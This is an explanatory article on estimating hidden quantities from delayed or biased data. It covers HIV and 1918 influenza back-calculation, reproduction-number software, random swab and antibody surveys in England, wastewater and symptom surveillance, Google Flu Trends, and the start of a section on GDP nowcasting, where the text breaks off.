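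The incubation period was uncertain even before treatment changed it. Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1991), in *The Impact of Uncertainty in the AIDS Incubation Period*, estimated it from three groups of patients and got substantially different results. The estimates all fitted the national AIDS counts equally well but implied quite different numbers of infections.

Later versions of the method did better. *Estimation of HIV incidence in the United States* used reports of HIV as well as AIDS and estimated 55,400 new infections a year for 2003–2006. A laboratory test that identifies recent infections gave 56,300 for 2006. Because the back-calculated figure is a four-year average, the agreement does little to show whether the method could have detected a change in 2006. *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections* (Bosh, Hall and colleagues, 2021) puts the peak at 130,400 infections a year in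 1984 and 1985. AIDS diagnoses were still rising in 1989, and the specialists at CDC's workshop expected them to keep rising until 1993.

### Philadelphia in 1918

Influenza deaths occur within weeks of infection, so the delays are easier to handle. In *Reconstructing influenza incidence by deconvolution of daily mortality time series*, Goldstein, Dushoff and colleagues (2009) reconstructed infections in the 1918 pandemic from daily deaths in Philadelphia and New York State. They took most of their delay distribution from 599 hospital autopsy reports. Death was most likely nine days after infection. For Philadelphia, they estimated infections on 111 days from 92 days of deaths, so there were more unknowns than observations.

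"Reconstructing influenza incidence by deconvolution of daily mortality time series" (2009) estimates daily infections in the 1918 influenza epidemic from recorded deaths. It uses the Richardson–Lucy algorithm, which comes from optics, where it sharpens blurred images. The first guess at the infections is the death curve moved back nine days. The algorithm calculates the deaths this guess implies, then raises infections on the days that could have led to deaths the guess missed and lowers them where the guess implies more deaths than were recorded. Each repetition fits the recorded deaths better, but eventually the algorithm starts fitting random variation in them. The paper therefore stops once the gap between expected and recorded deaths is no larger than chance would produce, which took six rounds for Philadelphia and four for New York State.

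The reconstructed infections in Philadelphia peaked around 1 or 2 October, about nine days before deaths did, and rose and fell more steeply than deaths. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that the number of people an average infectious person infected fell by more than half between 26 September and 3 October. The city council did not vote to close schools, churches and places of amusement until the evening of 3 October. If at least 2% of infections were fatal, at most 16% of those still susceptible caught the virus that week, too few to explain the fall. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that people had probably changed their behaviour before the authorities acted.

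Their dates are less certain than the overall pattern. They estimated that infections began to fall on 27 September, the day before a parade that drew 200,000 people, so they suggested that the parade had probably not spread the virus much. But in their own simulations, reconstructed growth ended about two days too early. Moving the fall two days later would put its start on 29 September, after the parade but still before the closures on 4 October. We can also infer that the fall preceded the closures without using deconvolution, because the growth of recorded deaths had clearly slowed by 5 or 6 October, when the closures could hardly have prevented many deaths.

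### Why not just move the curve back?

In the 1918 influenza pandemic, subtracting the average delay between illness and death from the date when deaths peaked would have located the peak of illness fairly well. *Time variations in the transmissibility of pandemic influenza in Prussia, Germany* reports a mean of 9 days from falling ill to death, and a back-calculated peak of illness 8 to 10 days before the peak of deaths.

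Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, object that shifting a curve back in time doesn't remove the blur caused by varying delays. In the three-day example, moving the deaths back by the mean delay of two days and dividing by 1% gives 1,000, 4,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 1,000 infections from Sunday to Thursday. The peak is on the right day but a quarter too low, and the outbreak seems to start a day early and end a day late. An official checking whether a closure on Wednesday stopped transmission would see a gradual decline that began before the closure. A fixed shift also ignores uncertainty about the mean delay and gives no estimate for the last few days.

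Some analysts instead subtracted a random delay from each case to reflect the variation between patients. Gostic and colleagues show that this is worse, because it spreads the infections out over time again. In the example, it would spread three days of infections over seven days and lower the peak from 8,000 to 5,000. Gostic and colleagues accept a simple shift when delays are short and vary little and transmission is steady. Deconvolution recovers peaks better, but it is sensitive to errors in the delay distribution and to the choice of when to stop iterating, and a reliable uncertainty interval is hard to calculate.

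### Estimating infections and transmission together

An epidemic grows when the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1, and shrinks when it is below. The renewal equation links R to infections:

I(t) = R(t) × [g(1) I(t−1) + g(2) I(t−2) + …]

The weight g(k) is the probability that k days pass between a person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. This gap is called the generation interval. The weights add up to 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of recent infections. If that average is 1,000 and 1,200 people catch the disease today, R is 1.2. Goldstein and colleagues calculated this ratio for Philadelphia.

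Missing a constant share of infections doesn't distort the estimate of R or the trend in cases, but a change in testing does. A wrong generation interval also distorts the estimate of R. Gostic and colleagues found that the estimate is too far from 1 if the assumed interval is too long, and too close to 1 if it is too short.

The equation also helps reduce the instability. For infections to alternate between 2,000 and none, R would have to drop to zero every other day. Joint models of infections and reports use this equation and assume that R changes smoothly. A computer then searches for R curves whose predicted reports match the data. This excludes infection histories with wild swings, because they would need implausible values of R.

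Software for estimating R multiplied during the Covid-19 pandemic, and *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (2026) describes a three-day meeting that researchers and health officials held to take stock of it. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, compared six programs, including their own, ConvRt, on simulated epidemics where they knew the true R. These are the average errors in R for four of the programs on a simulated influenza season:

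| Program | How it obtains infections | Error looking back | Error for the latest week | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvRt | Deconvolution with smoothing | 0.008 | 0.041 | 3 seconds |
| EpiNow2 | Joint model | 0.008 | 0.043 | 36 minutes |
| estimateR | Deconvolution | 0.017 | 0.072 | 1 second |
| EpiEstim | Treats reports as infections | 0.074 | 0.072 | under 1 second |

In retrospective estimates of R, the programs that reconstructed infections were far more accurate than EpiEstim, the most widely used program, whose estimates lag by roughly the reporting delay. For the latest week, the errors of the two best programs were about five times as large, and estimateR was no more accurate than EpiEstim. Deconvolution doesn't help much with the last few days unless it is combined with a sensible assumption about them.

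ConvRt performed poorly when R jumped from one day to the next. Its curve was too smooth and its intervals missed the true values. The comparison was also easier than real-time estimation, because every program received final counts without the gaps that recent data usually have.

On real US influenza data, the later estimate of R for 31 December 2023 was about 0.9. Using only data up to that day, ConvRt estimated 1.0 and EpiNow2 estimated 1.1, so a shrinking epidemic would have appeared to be still growing. EpiNow2's 95% intervals contained its own later estimates only 76% of the time, compared with 96% for ConvRt.

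ConvRt has a separate setting for how strongly to hold R steady over the most recent days. Goldwasser and colleagues say the right value can't be determined from the data, because it depends on beliefs about infections that haven't yet produced reports. They suggest running the program with many values. At the end of December 2023, some values showed R falling sharply and others showed almost no fall. Four weeks later, with their preferred degree of overall smoothing, every value put R just below 1.

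## Why can a small random sample beat millions of case reports?

Even a perfect nowcast of confirmed cases leaves out undetected infections, and the share of infections detected can change from week to week. Suppose 10,000 people in a town of one million are infected, and that number stays the same while the town expands its testing.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the infection | 10,000 | 10,000 |
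| Share of them who get a test | 20% | 40% |
| Share of everyone else who gets a test | 1% | 4% |
| Tests | 11,900 | 43,600 |
| Cases found | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 16.8% | 9.2% |

The true prevalence, meaning the share of people infected at a given time, is 1% in both weeks, but cases double. Dividing cases by the number of tests doesn't help, because the share of tests that are positive nearly halves. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) describes both errors in England's routine Covid-19 tests. Positive results overstated prevalence as a share of the people tested and understated it as a share of the population.

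The town could instead test 10,000 people picked at random. About 100 would test positive, giving an estimate of 1% with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, regardless of how many other people sought tests that week.

### Two surveys of England

England had two programmes of this kind. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, set up the Coronavirus Infection Survey quickly. An ethics committee approved the plan on 21 April 2020 and the first participant joined five days later, according to a timeline from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS). On 10 May, ONS published its first estimate, that about 136,000 people in England (0.24%) would test positive.

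ONS began with households that had answered its earlier surveys, then switched to random addresses from a national list. *External review by Patrick Sturgis* reports that after the switch, ONS invited 1,400,783 households and 177,923 registered, or about 13%. Participants gave nose and throat swabs weekly for a month and then monthly, whether or not they felt ill. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* (2026) analyses swabs from 451,079 people in England up to March 2023. The survey left out hospitals and care homes.

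The other programme was REACT-1, run by Imperial College London. It picked people aged five and over from the list of patients registered with the National Health Service, which covers nearly everyone. REACT-1 invited new people to each of its 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022, whereas ONS went back to the same households. Participants swabbed themselves at home. Altogether, REACT-1 sent 14.0 million invitations and got back 2.5 million valid swabs, a response rate of 17.9% (Atchison, Gilby and colleagues, 2025, *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias*).

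### What routine testing had missed

In REACT-1's third round, in summer 2020, only 54 of 162,821 swabs were positive. In March 2022, estimated prevalence reached 6.37%, the highest of any round. *Twin peaks* (Elliott, Eales and colleagues, 2022) found that 2.6% of people without symptoms were positive that month. Most of them would have had little reason to seek a test.

The surveys also helped measure ascertainment, the share of infections that case reports capture. *The estimated disease burden of acute COVID-19 in the Netherlands in 2020* used ONS data to estimate that this share was 38.7% in England between mid-September and late November 2020. It then applied the same share to Dutch case reports, on the strong assumption that testing worked much the same way in both countries.

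A count of infections that didn't depend on who sought a test also let researchers estimate how dangerous an infection was. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* estimates that an infection had a 7.0% chance of sending someone aged 65 or over to hospital before the Alpha variant took over in December 2020, and a 1.9% chance by the Delta period in 2021, after the vaccine rollout. Meanwhile, infections became far more common. About 13.5% of people in England had caught the virus by early December 2020, whereas the Omicron BA.2 variant infected about 46% in three and a half months of 2022.

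These totals also depend on how long infections stay detectable, because a swab survey measures how many people are positive on a given day, not how many catch the virus that day. If 1% of people are positive, about 0.1% catch it each day if infections stay detectable for ten days, and about 0.2% if they stay detectable for five. The size of the ONS survey did not reduce the uncertainty about duration. The ONS data gave an estimate of 23.0% infected during the Delta period. Substituting durations from frequent testing of US basketball players and staff raised this to 35.1%, although only 238 people in that group had positive Delta tests.

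Local estimates were also imprecise. In the REACT-1 rounds that Nicholson and colleagues examined, a local authority might contribute only a few hundred swabs. At 1% prevalence, 300 swabs would contain about three positives. Nicholson and colleagues therefore used the survey to correct the much larger set of routine tests. For each region, they estimated how much higher the odds of getting a test were for infected people than for uninfected people. In the imaginary town, those odds were about 25 times as high in week 1 and 16 times as high in week 2. An analyst can use that ratio, the town's population and its test results to solve for the number of infections. The corrected local estimates agreed with REACT-1's own and were more precise. However, the ratio drifts as testing changes, so the method needs continued random surveys.

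Random-sample surveys were expensive to run. The ONS survey cost £988.5 million, according to the ONS's reply to a freedom-of-information request, *FOI Ref*. That is about £1,700 for each of the roughly 585,000 people enrolled across the UK, most of whom gave many swabs. No comparable total is available for REACT-1, but the Department of Health and Social Care's contract notice *REACT* (2021) shows that one logistics contract grew from £29.2 million to £65.2 million when the department extended it by four months.

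The government stopped funding REACT-1 in March 2022 as part of its policy of living with the virus, but kept the ONS survey for another year. The *COVID-19 and Respiratory Infection Survey (CRIS)* (2023) followed. In the winter of 2023–24, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) ran a joint study with ONS of about 150,000 people in England and Scotland, who used rapid lateral flow tests at home.

### Why more data may not help

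Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random. If n people out of a population of N end up in the data, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the population's standard deviation, which measures how much people differ in the outcome. Across the whole population, ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being recorded.

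The error equals the covariance between being recorded and the outcome, divided by the recorded share f = n/N. That covariance is ρ times σ times the standard deviation of being recorded, √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives ρσ√((1 − f)/f), which equals ρσ√((N − n)/n). This derivation assumes only that the recorded values are correct.

For the town in week 1, ρ is 0.174, the square root is 9.1 and σ is 0.0995. Their product is 0.158, the gap between the 16.8% of tests that were positive and the true 1%.

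In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and is typically about 1/√N. This cancels the N in the square root, so a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for a country as for a town. When people's chance of being recorded depends on the outcome, ρ no longer shrinks as the population grows, and even a tiny correlation can cause a large error.

Using a large survey from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would understate Trump's support by about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. To be as accurate as a random sample of 10,000, a survey with the same correlation would need answers from a fifth of eligible voters, about 46 million people.

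The margin of error that pollsters usually publish doesn't include this bias. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, so a large biased survey looks more trustworthy than a small one. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in a 2024 US election poll. The error in Trump's share was within the usual margin in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but was more than ten standard errors in California and Texas, which had some of the biggest samples.

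### A quarter of a million answers a week

Researchers can calculate ρ only when they know the true answer. Covid-19 vaccination in the US was a rare case where they nearly did, because the CDC collected counts of doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three surveys that asked adults whether they had had a first dose.

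| Survey | How it reached people | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Facebook news feed | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Text message and email | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Standing panel recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The Household Pulse lost over 99% of its effective sample size by May. Axios-Ipsos's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's figures had errors, but Bradley and colleagues reached the same conclusion after allowing for errors of 5% and 10%.

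The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because it had too few people with no education beyond high school. They made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race but was still far off, so the people who answered must have differed from those who didn't in other ways. Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook at the time. But a small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, and two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC figure.

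The Facebook survey's designers replied in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accepted that it overestimated vaccination but said they had built it to spot changes and compare places, which it can do despite a steady bias. By early May its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's (rank correlation 0.8). They calculated that by summer a random sample would need 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states equally well. They also pointed out that some respondents may have answered wrongly, in which case ρ no longer measures only who took part.

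The ranking result is a good defence of using the survey to decide which states need help. It is a weaker defence of using the survey to track trends. The error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The small panel was much better for estimating what share of Americans had received a vaccine.

### When people decline the invitation

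The ONS survey and REACT-1 invited people at random, but participation was voluntary. REACT-1's response rate fell from 30.5% in its first round to 11.7% in two rounds in 2021. Atchison and colleagues say that groups with more infections and fewer vaccinations were less likely to take part, and that REACT-1 probably underestimated prevalence even after weighting.

Suppose 5% of people are infected, and 10% of them return a swab compared with 12% of everyone else. The survey would then estimate prevalence at 4.2%. With 100,000 swabs, the published margin of error would be about 0.1 points, and the true figure would be far outside it. This error is still much smaller than that of the town's routine tests, whose positive share in week 1 was 17 times the true prevalence.

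In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the latest fortnightly release on the COVID-19 Infection Survey* (2021), the statistician Sheila Bird said that the ONS survey's low response rates could be a problem for national estimates but were less likely to hinder comparisons over time within an age group.

Paying people raises response rates. In a randomised trial during REACT-1, 3.4% of people aged 18 to 22 returned a swab when offered nothing, 8.1% when offered £10 and 18.2% when offered £30. Reminder letters and text messages made little difference.

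### Antibody surveys and false positives

Swabs detect current infections, but antibodies in the blood are evidence of past ones, so an antibody survey can estimate how many people have ever caught a virus. The ONS team tested 3,298 people for antibodies to cover the months before its survey began, and estimated that 6.3% of people in England had caught the virus by 1 May 2020.

Such surveys have to allow for errors in the test. Sensitivity is the share of previously infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of never-infected people who test negative. If the true infected share is π, the share testing positive is

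p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The second part is the false positives. Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 1.5% of people test positive and the test's sensitivity is 80%. If its specificity is 99.5%, the estimated share infected is 0.010/0.795, or about 1.3%. If its specificity is 98.5%, the estimate is zero, because false positives alone would account for all the positive results. Testing more people doesn't show which estimate is right. The laboratory has to run the test on many blood samples that it knows are negative, and even 400 of them would give only about two false positives at 99.5% specificity and six at 98.5%. The difference matters less when infections are common. If 20% of people test positive, the estimates are 24.5% and 23.6%.

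An early survey in Santa Clara County, California, in 2020 ran into this difficulty. After extensive scrutiny, the researchers published revised estimates of 1.2% before weighting the sample to match the county's population and 2.8% after, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. The result therefore also depended heavily on who had taken part. One reanalysis gave a range of 0.27% to 3.21%, and another gave 0% to 2.1%.

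The second reanalysis put the test's specificity between 98.8% and 99.8%. If 1.5% of people tested positive, that range alone would move the estimated share infected from about 0.4% to 1.6%. At the high end, the same deaths are spread over four times as many infections, so the virus looks a quarter as deadly.

Other blood samples from the San Francisco Bay Area suggested that few people had been infected. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* found antibodies in one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%) and one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) in early April. But neither group was a random sample of the population.

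One remedy for false positives is to confirm positive results with a second test. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* did this in August 2020 and estimated that 3.9% of residents had antibodies (95% interval 2.4% to 6.0%), which implied about five times as many infections as testing had found. False positives mattered much less for REACT-1's swabs, because even if all 54 positives in its third round had been false, the test's specificity would have been about 99.97%.

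Antibodies also fade. A case study in REF 2021, the UK's assessment of university research, lists work from October 2020 on declining antibody positivity among 365,000 adults in REACT-2, Imperial's series of antibody surveys. Suppose 10% of a population catches a virus in spring, and a test detects 90% of those infections in summer but only 60% by winter. Ignoring false positives, the share testing positive falls from 9% to 6%, even though the share who have ever been infected is still 10%. An analyst can use a lower sensitivity for older infections, but must know when people caught the virus, which back-calculation tries to estimate.

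## Do sewage and symptom data give earlier warning?

The ONS survey gave sound estimates of how many people in England had Covid-19, but they typically came out 10 to 24 days after participants took their swabs (Brainard, Lake and colleagues, 2023, *Comparison of surveillance systems for monitoring COVID-19 in England*). Health agencies have therefore looked for faster proxies, indicators that usually rise and fall with infections but don't count them. Two kinds that don't depend on anyone taking a test are the amount of virus in sewage and the symptoms people report before a doctor diagnoses them.

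### From sewage to a trend

Epidemiologists began testing sewage widely in the 1990s, during the campaign to eradicate polio. Only about one poliovirus infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread a long way before doctors see a case. But infected people shed it into the sewers even if they have no symptoms. Many people with Covid-19 also shed fragments of the virus's genetic material, RNA, in their stool, sometimes for weeks.

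A machine at the treatment plant typically takes small amounts of sewage over 24 hours and mixes them into one sample. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the RNA and uses PCR, the method behind the standard Covid-19 test, to measure how many copies of a viral gene each litre of sewage contains.

Rain dilutes sewage, so the concentration can fall when infections haven't. Normalization is an attempt to correct for this. The simplest version multiplies the concentration by the flow through the plant, as Irwin, Prystajecky and colleagues (2026), in *Wastewater surveillance as an early warning indicator for norovirus*, did in British Columbia:

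copies per litre × litres per day = copies per day

Multiplying the virus concentration by the flow of sewage corrects for dilution, so twice as much water at half the concentration gives the same result. Some laboratories instead divide by the concentration of pepper mild mottle virus, a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers, which indicates how much human waste the sample contains. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods gave almost the same trend in Montpellier, France. But these adjustments don't always improve the match with illness. In British Columbia, adjusting for flow lowered the correlation with hospital admissions from 0.69 to 0.62.

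Turning the result into a number of infected people takes another step:

infected people = copies per day / (copies shed per infected person per day × share that survives the sewer)

Suppose 5 trillion copies of viral RNA reach a sewage plant each day and half of all copies survive the journey. That implies 10,000 infected people if each sheds 1 billion copies a day on average, but only 1,000 if the average is 10 billion. *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England* (Morvan, Lo Jacomo and colleagues, 2022) found that the amount of virus in stool was the largest source of uncertainty in this kind of calculation. Its estimates agreed reasonably well with the ONS survey in 60% of areas. The sewage contained less virus than expected in 28% of areas, perhaps because groundwater had leaked in or RNA had decayed, and more than expected in 12%.

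A trend is easier to estimate because shedding and survival cancel out if they stay constant, as a steady ascertainment rate does in case counts. The size of a rise can still mislead, however. At eight wastewater plants in California, a tenfold rise in viral RNA went with about a fourfold rise in reported cases, according to *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids*. Random error in the sewage measurements may explain part of that gap, since it makes the fitted relationship look weaker than it is.

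### Counting symptoms before diagnoses

Syndromic surveillance counts people with certain symptoms without waiting for a diagnosis. *Describing the indirect impact of COVID-19 on healthcare utilisation* lists five national systems in England, covering the NHS 111 health advice service, family doctors during and outside normal hours, emergency departments and ambulance calls. The figures are usually available within a day or two, and the method can work for a new disease before a test exists.

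Symptom counts are hard to interpret because many illnesses share the same symptoms. In British Columbia, at least 595 people went to the monitored emergency departments with diarrhoea, nausea or vomiting every week, whether or not norovirus was spreading widely. The counts also depend on people's willingness to seek help. In spring 2020, calls to NHS 111 about eye problems were about a quarter lower than a year earlier, probably because people were putting off minor complaints.

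Web searches can reveal illness even earlier. *Providing early indication of regional anomalies in COVID-19 case counts in England* points out that most people with a flu-like illness don't seek healthcare but do look up their symptoms. From March 2020, the UK's health agency worked with Microsoft and University College London on using Bing searches to find areas where Covid-19 was rising unexpectedly fast.

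### Earlier than what?

In New Haven, Connecticut, Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the virus in sewage sludge daily from 19 March to 1 June 2020. The sewage data were 6 to 8 days ahead of positive tests counted by the date they were reported, but only 0 to 2 days ahead of tests counted by the date people gave their samples. They were 1 to 4 days ahead of hospital admissions. Most of the lead over reported tests therefore came from slow reporting, and faster reporting would have given nearly as early a warning as sewage.

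That comparison also overstated how early sewage data could give warning. The team dated each sludge sample by the day it was taken, as if the result had been available at once, although they picked up the frozen samples only once a week. Even a two-day wait for sewage results would have cut the lead over reported tests to 4 to 6 days.

Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in *Making waves*, found that many studies had similarly ignored the time needed to process sewage. They worked out what lead was plausible if people could get a test as soon as they felt ill:

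- The virus appears in stool between two days before symptoms and three days after.
- Sewage results arrive one to three days after that.
- Clinical test results arrive zero to three days after symptoms begin.

Sewage results can arrive anywhere from four days before clinical results to six days after them. At best, sewage results arrive one day before symptoms start and clinical results three days after. At worst, sewage results arrive six days after symptoms start and clinical results arrive on the first day of symptoms. The lead could be longer where tests are scarce or many infections cause no symptoms.

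Studies disagree about when infected people shed the virus. *SARS-CoV-2 RNA concentrations in wastewater foreshadow dynamics* treated the viral load as a convolution of new cases with a shedding curve, much as deaths are a convolution of past infections, and inferred that shedding peaks early, probably before symptoms. But the patient studies that Bibby and colleagues reviewed found more virus in stool after symptoms began. In experiments on 12 monkeys, only two had virus in their stool before they developed a fever.

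Later evaluations also give quite different lead times. The table includes results from England, British Columbia and Montpellier, and from a city of one million people studied in *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)*.

| Place and disease | Compared with | Lead of sewage |
|---|---|---|
| England, Covid-19 | Reported cases | About 4 days |
| England, Covid-19 | ONS random survey | No clear lead |
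| British Columbia, norovirus | Hospital admissions | 2 weeks |
| British Columbia, norovirus | Emergency visits | None, or 1 week behind |
| Montpellier, Covid-19 to mid-2023 | Hospital admissions | 8–12 days |
| City of one million, Covid-19 | Diagnoses | 5 days |
| City of one million, influenza | Diagnoses | 9–10 days |
| City of one million, RSV | Diagnoses | None |

An indicator can easily give earlier warning than hospital admissions, because people usually fall ill some time before they are admitted. In British Columbia, emergency visits rose about as early as the sewage signal, so a hospital could have got much the same warning from its own records. But Irwin and colleagues used weekly data, which could hide a lead of a few days. For influenza, *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* cites a study in which the sewage signal lagged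 ordinary surveillance by about a week.

In England, Morvan and colleagues found no clear lead for sewage over the survey when they compared the dates on which swabs and sewage samples were taken. Officials could still have learned of a rise from sewage first, because survey results took much longer to publish.

The Montpellier study ran for more than five years, and its team included staff of the water company Veolia. Liabeuf and colleagues shifted the sewage curve in time to find the best match with each of 15 health indicators. Sewage came first in 83% of the statistically significant results. But they searched for leads of up to 30 days and lags of only up to 15, so chance alone would have put sewage first about two-thirds of the time. In the first Omicron wave, emergency visits and other symptom-based counts rose before the sewage signal.

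Liabeuf and colleagues acknowledge that matching whole curves after the event doesn't show that anyone could have spotted the rise at the time. A better test is whether adding sewage data improves forecasts. *EpiFlow* (2026) tested this for Covid-19 hospital admissions in Virginia and found sewage data useful even when few people were infected or reports were late.

### Early alarms and false alarms

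An agency also has to decide how large a rise should trigger an alarm. Suppose chance typically moves a town's weekly sewage reading up or down by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), and infections double every week once an outbreak begins.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in 50 quiet weeks | Average wait in a real outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 8 | 1.6 weeks |
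| 4 times normal | 1 | 2.3 weeks |
| 8 times normal | 0.07 | 3.3 weeks |

If the town has two outbreaks a year, four in five alarms at the lowest threshold will be false, and officials will probably start ignoring them. Raising the threshold to four times normal prevents most of the false alarms but delays the real ones by about five days, which is more than the lead over reported cases in England.

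Taking more samples makes the alarm faster and more reliable. If the town takes four independent samples a week and averages them, chance variation on the logarithmic scale halves. An alarm set at twice the normal level then produces about one false alarm a year and takes 1.5 weeks on average to detect an outbreak. The real gain would be smaller, because a wet week affects all four samples.

Another option is a CUSUM chart, which adds up how far successive readings exceed normal, so a modest rise can trigger an alarm if it lasts. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* uses these charts and reports that sewage readings peaked an average of 5.2 days before cases. That figure is hard to translate into warning time because nobody can recognise a peak until readings have started to fall.

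### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The CDC already published this figure, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and used the 45 terms that matched best.

With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball followed the flu closely because both have a winter season. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but the model was still partly detecting winter. It missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

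Google revised the model that year. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimates were more than double the CDC's. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

Many people blamed Google's overestimates of flu on alarming news coverage, which could have made healthy people search for flu. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues replied in 2014 that one season's panic could not explain two years of overestimates. In *Mistaken Analysis* (2014), Lazer criticised Google for assuming that the relationship between flu searches and flu stayed constant while its search technology was changing. In June 2011, for example, Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu had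 not increased. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 search terms it used to estimate flu.

A simple model using past CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36% lower than Google Flu Trends. A model that combined the CDC figures with Flu Trends, and corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors, had an average error 52% lower than Flu Trends alone. The searches contained useful information, but Google needed to keep checking them against CDC's figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

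Later search models tried to remove the effect of news coverage. *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* did this for England and obtained estimates one to two weeks ahead of confirmed cases. Raw search counts did much worse. Brainard and colleagues compared several indicators with the ONS survey from September 2020 to November 2021. Unadjusted sewage readings had a correlation of 0.63 with the survey, but searches for "coronavirus" had a correlation of −0.37. People may have started typing "covid" instead, although searches for that word had a correlation of only 0.08.

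### Recalibrating a proxy

A proxy drifts when its relationship to the hidden state changes. Even confirmed cases can drift. *Did COVID-19 surveillance system sensitivity change after Omicron?* (Brainard, 2025) estimates that testing in England detected 42.5% of new infections while Delta was dominant but only 8.9% under Omicron BA.2. The same number of confirmed cases therefore meant nearly five times as many infections under BA.2. Sewage data can drift too. Liabeuf and colleagues cite an estimate that people with Omicron shed 50–60% less virus in their stool. If so, infections could double as Omicron spread with almost no change in the amount of virus in sewage.

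The remedy is to keep recalibrating the proxy against a slower but sounder measure, such as a random survey:

current estimate = latest survey estimate × (proxy now / proxy at the time of the survey)

If a survey found 2% of people infected two weeks ago and the viral load in sewage has since risen by half, the current estimate is 3%. This assumes only that shedding has stayed constant for those two weeks. If shedding halves gradually over six months, an estimate calibrated two weeks ago is only about 5% too low, while one calibrated six months ago is 50% too low. A sudden change in shedding, such as when a new variant arrives, can still make the estimate wrong until the next survey result.

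The relationship between usage logs and dependence on AI could drift in the same way. For example, adding a chatbot to a popular product might raise use without making it any harder for people to manage without AI.

Recalibration works only while someone keeps collecting the slower data. France's national database of Covid-19 tests closed on 30 June 2023. After that, Liabeuf and colleagues could compare Montpellier's sewage data only with virus tests from one hospital, whose patients were not a random sample of the city.

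## How do economists estimate the present economy, and how wrong are the first figures?

Economists also check quick indicators against slower, more reliable ones, such as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes its first GDP estimate about four weeks after a quarter ends. Some trade and inventory reports for the final month are still missing, so BEA fills the gaps with assumptions. It publishes two more estimates over the next two months and usually revises past quarters again each September, when it has fuller records.

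On 29 October 2026, BEA estimated that output had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Four weeks later, BEA raised the estimate to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), mainly because of higher estimates of investment and consumer spending. An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year at the same pace, so a rate of 4.3% means that output grew by about 1.1% during the quarter.

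### Adding up the parts or finding a common movement

GDPNow, a model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, imitates BEA's method. It estimates 13 components of GDP, largely from the monthly data BEA uses, and adds them up without anyone adjusting the result by judgement.

Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, works through one component, business investment in structures such as offices and factories, for the third quarter of 2025. In early October, GDPNow had construction spending for July and used forecasts for August and September. Together these implied that spending was falling at an annual rate of 6.8%. A bridge equation, which is a regression linking monthly data to a quarterly component, converts that figure:

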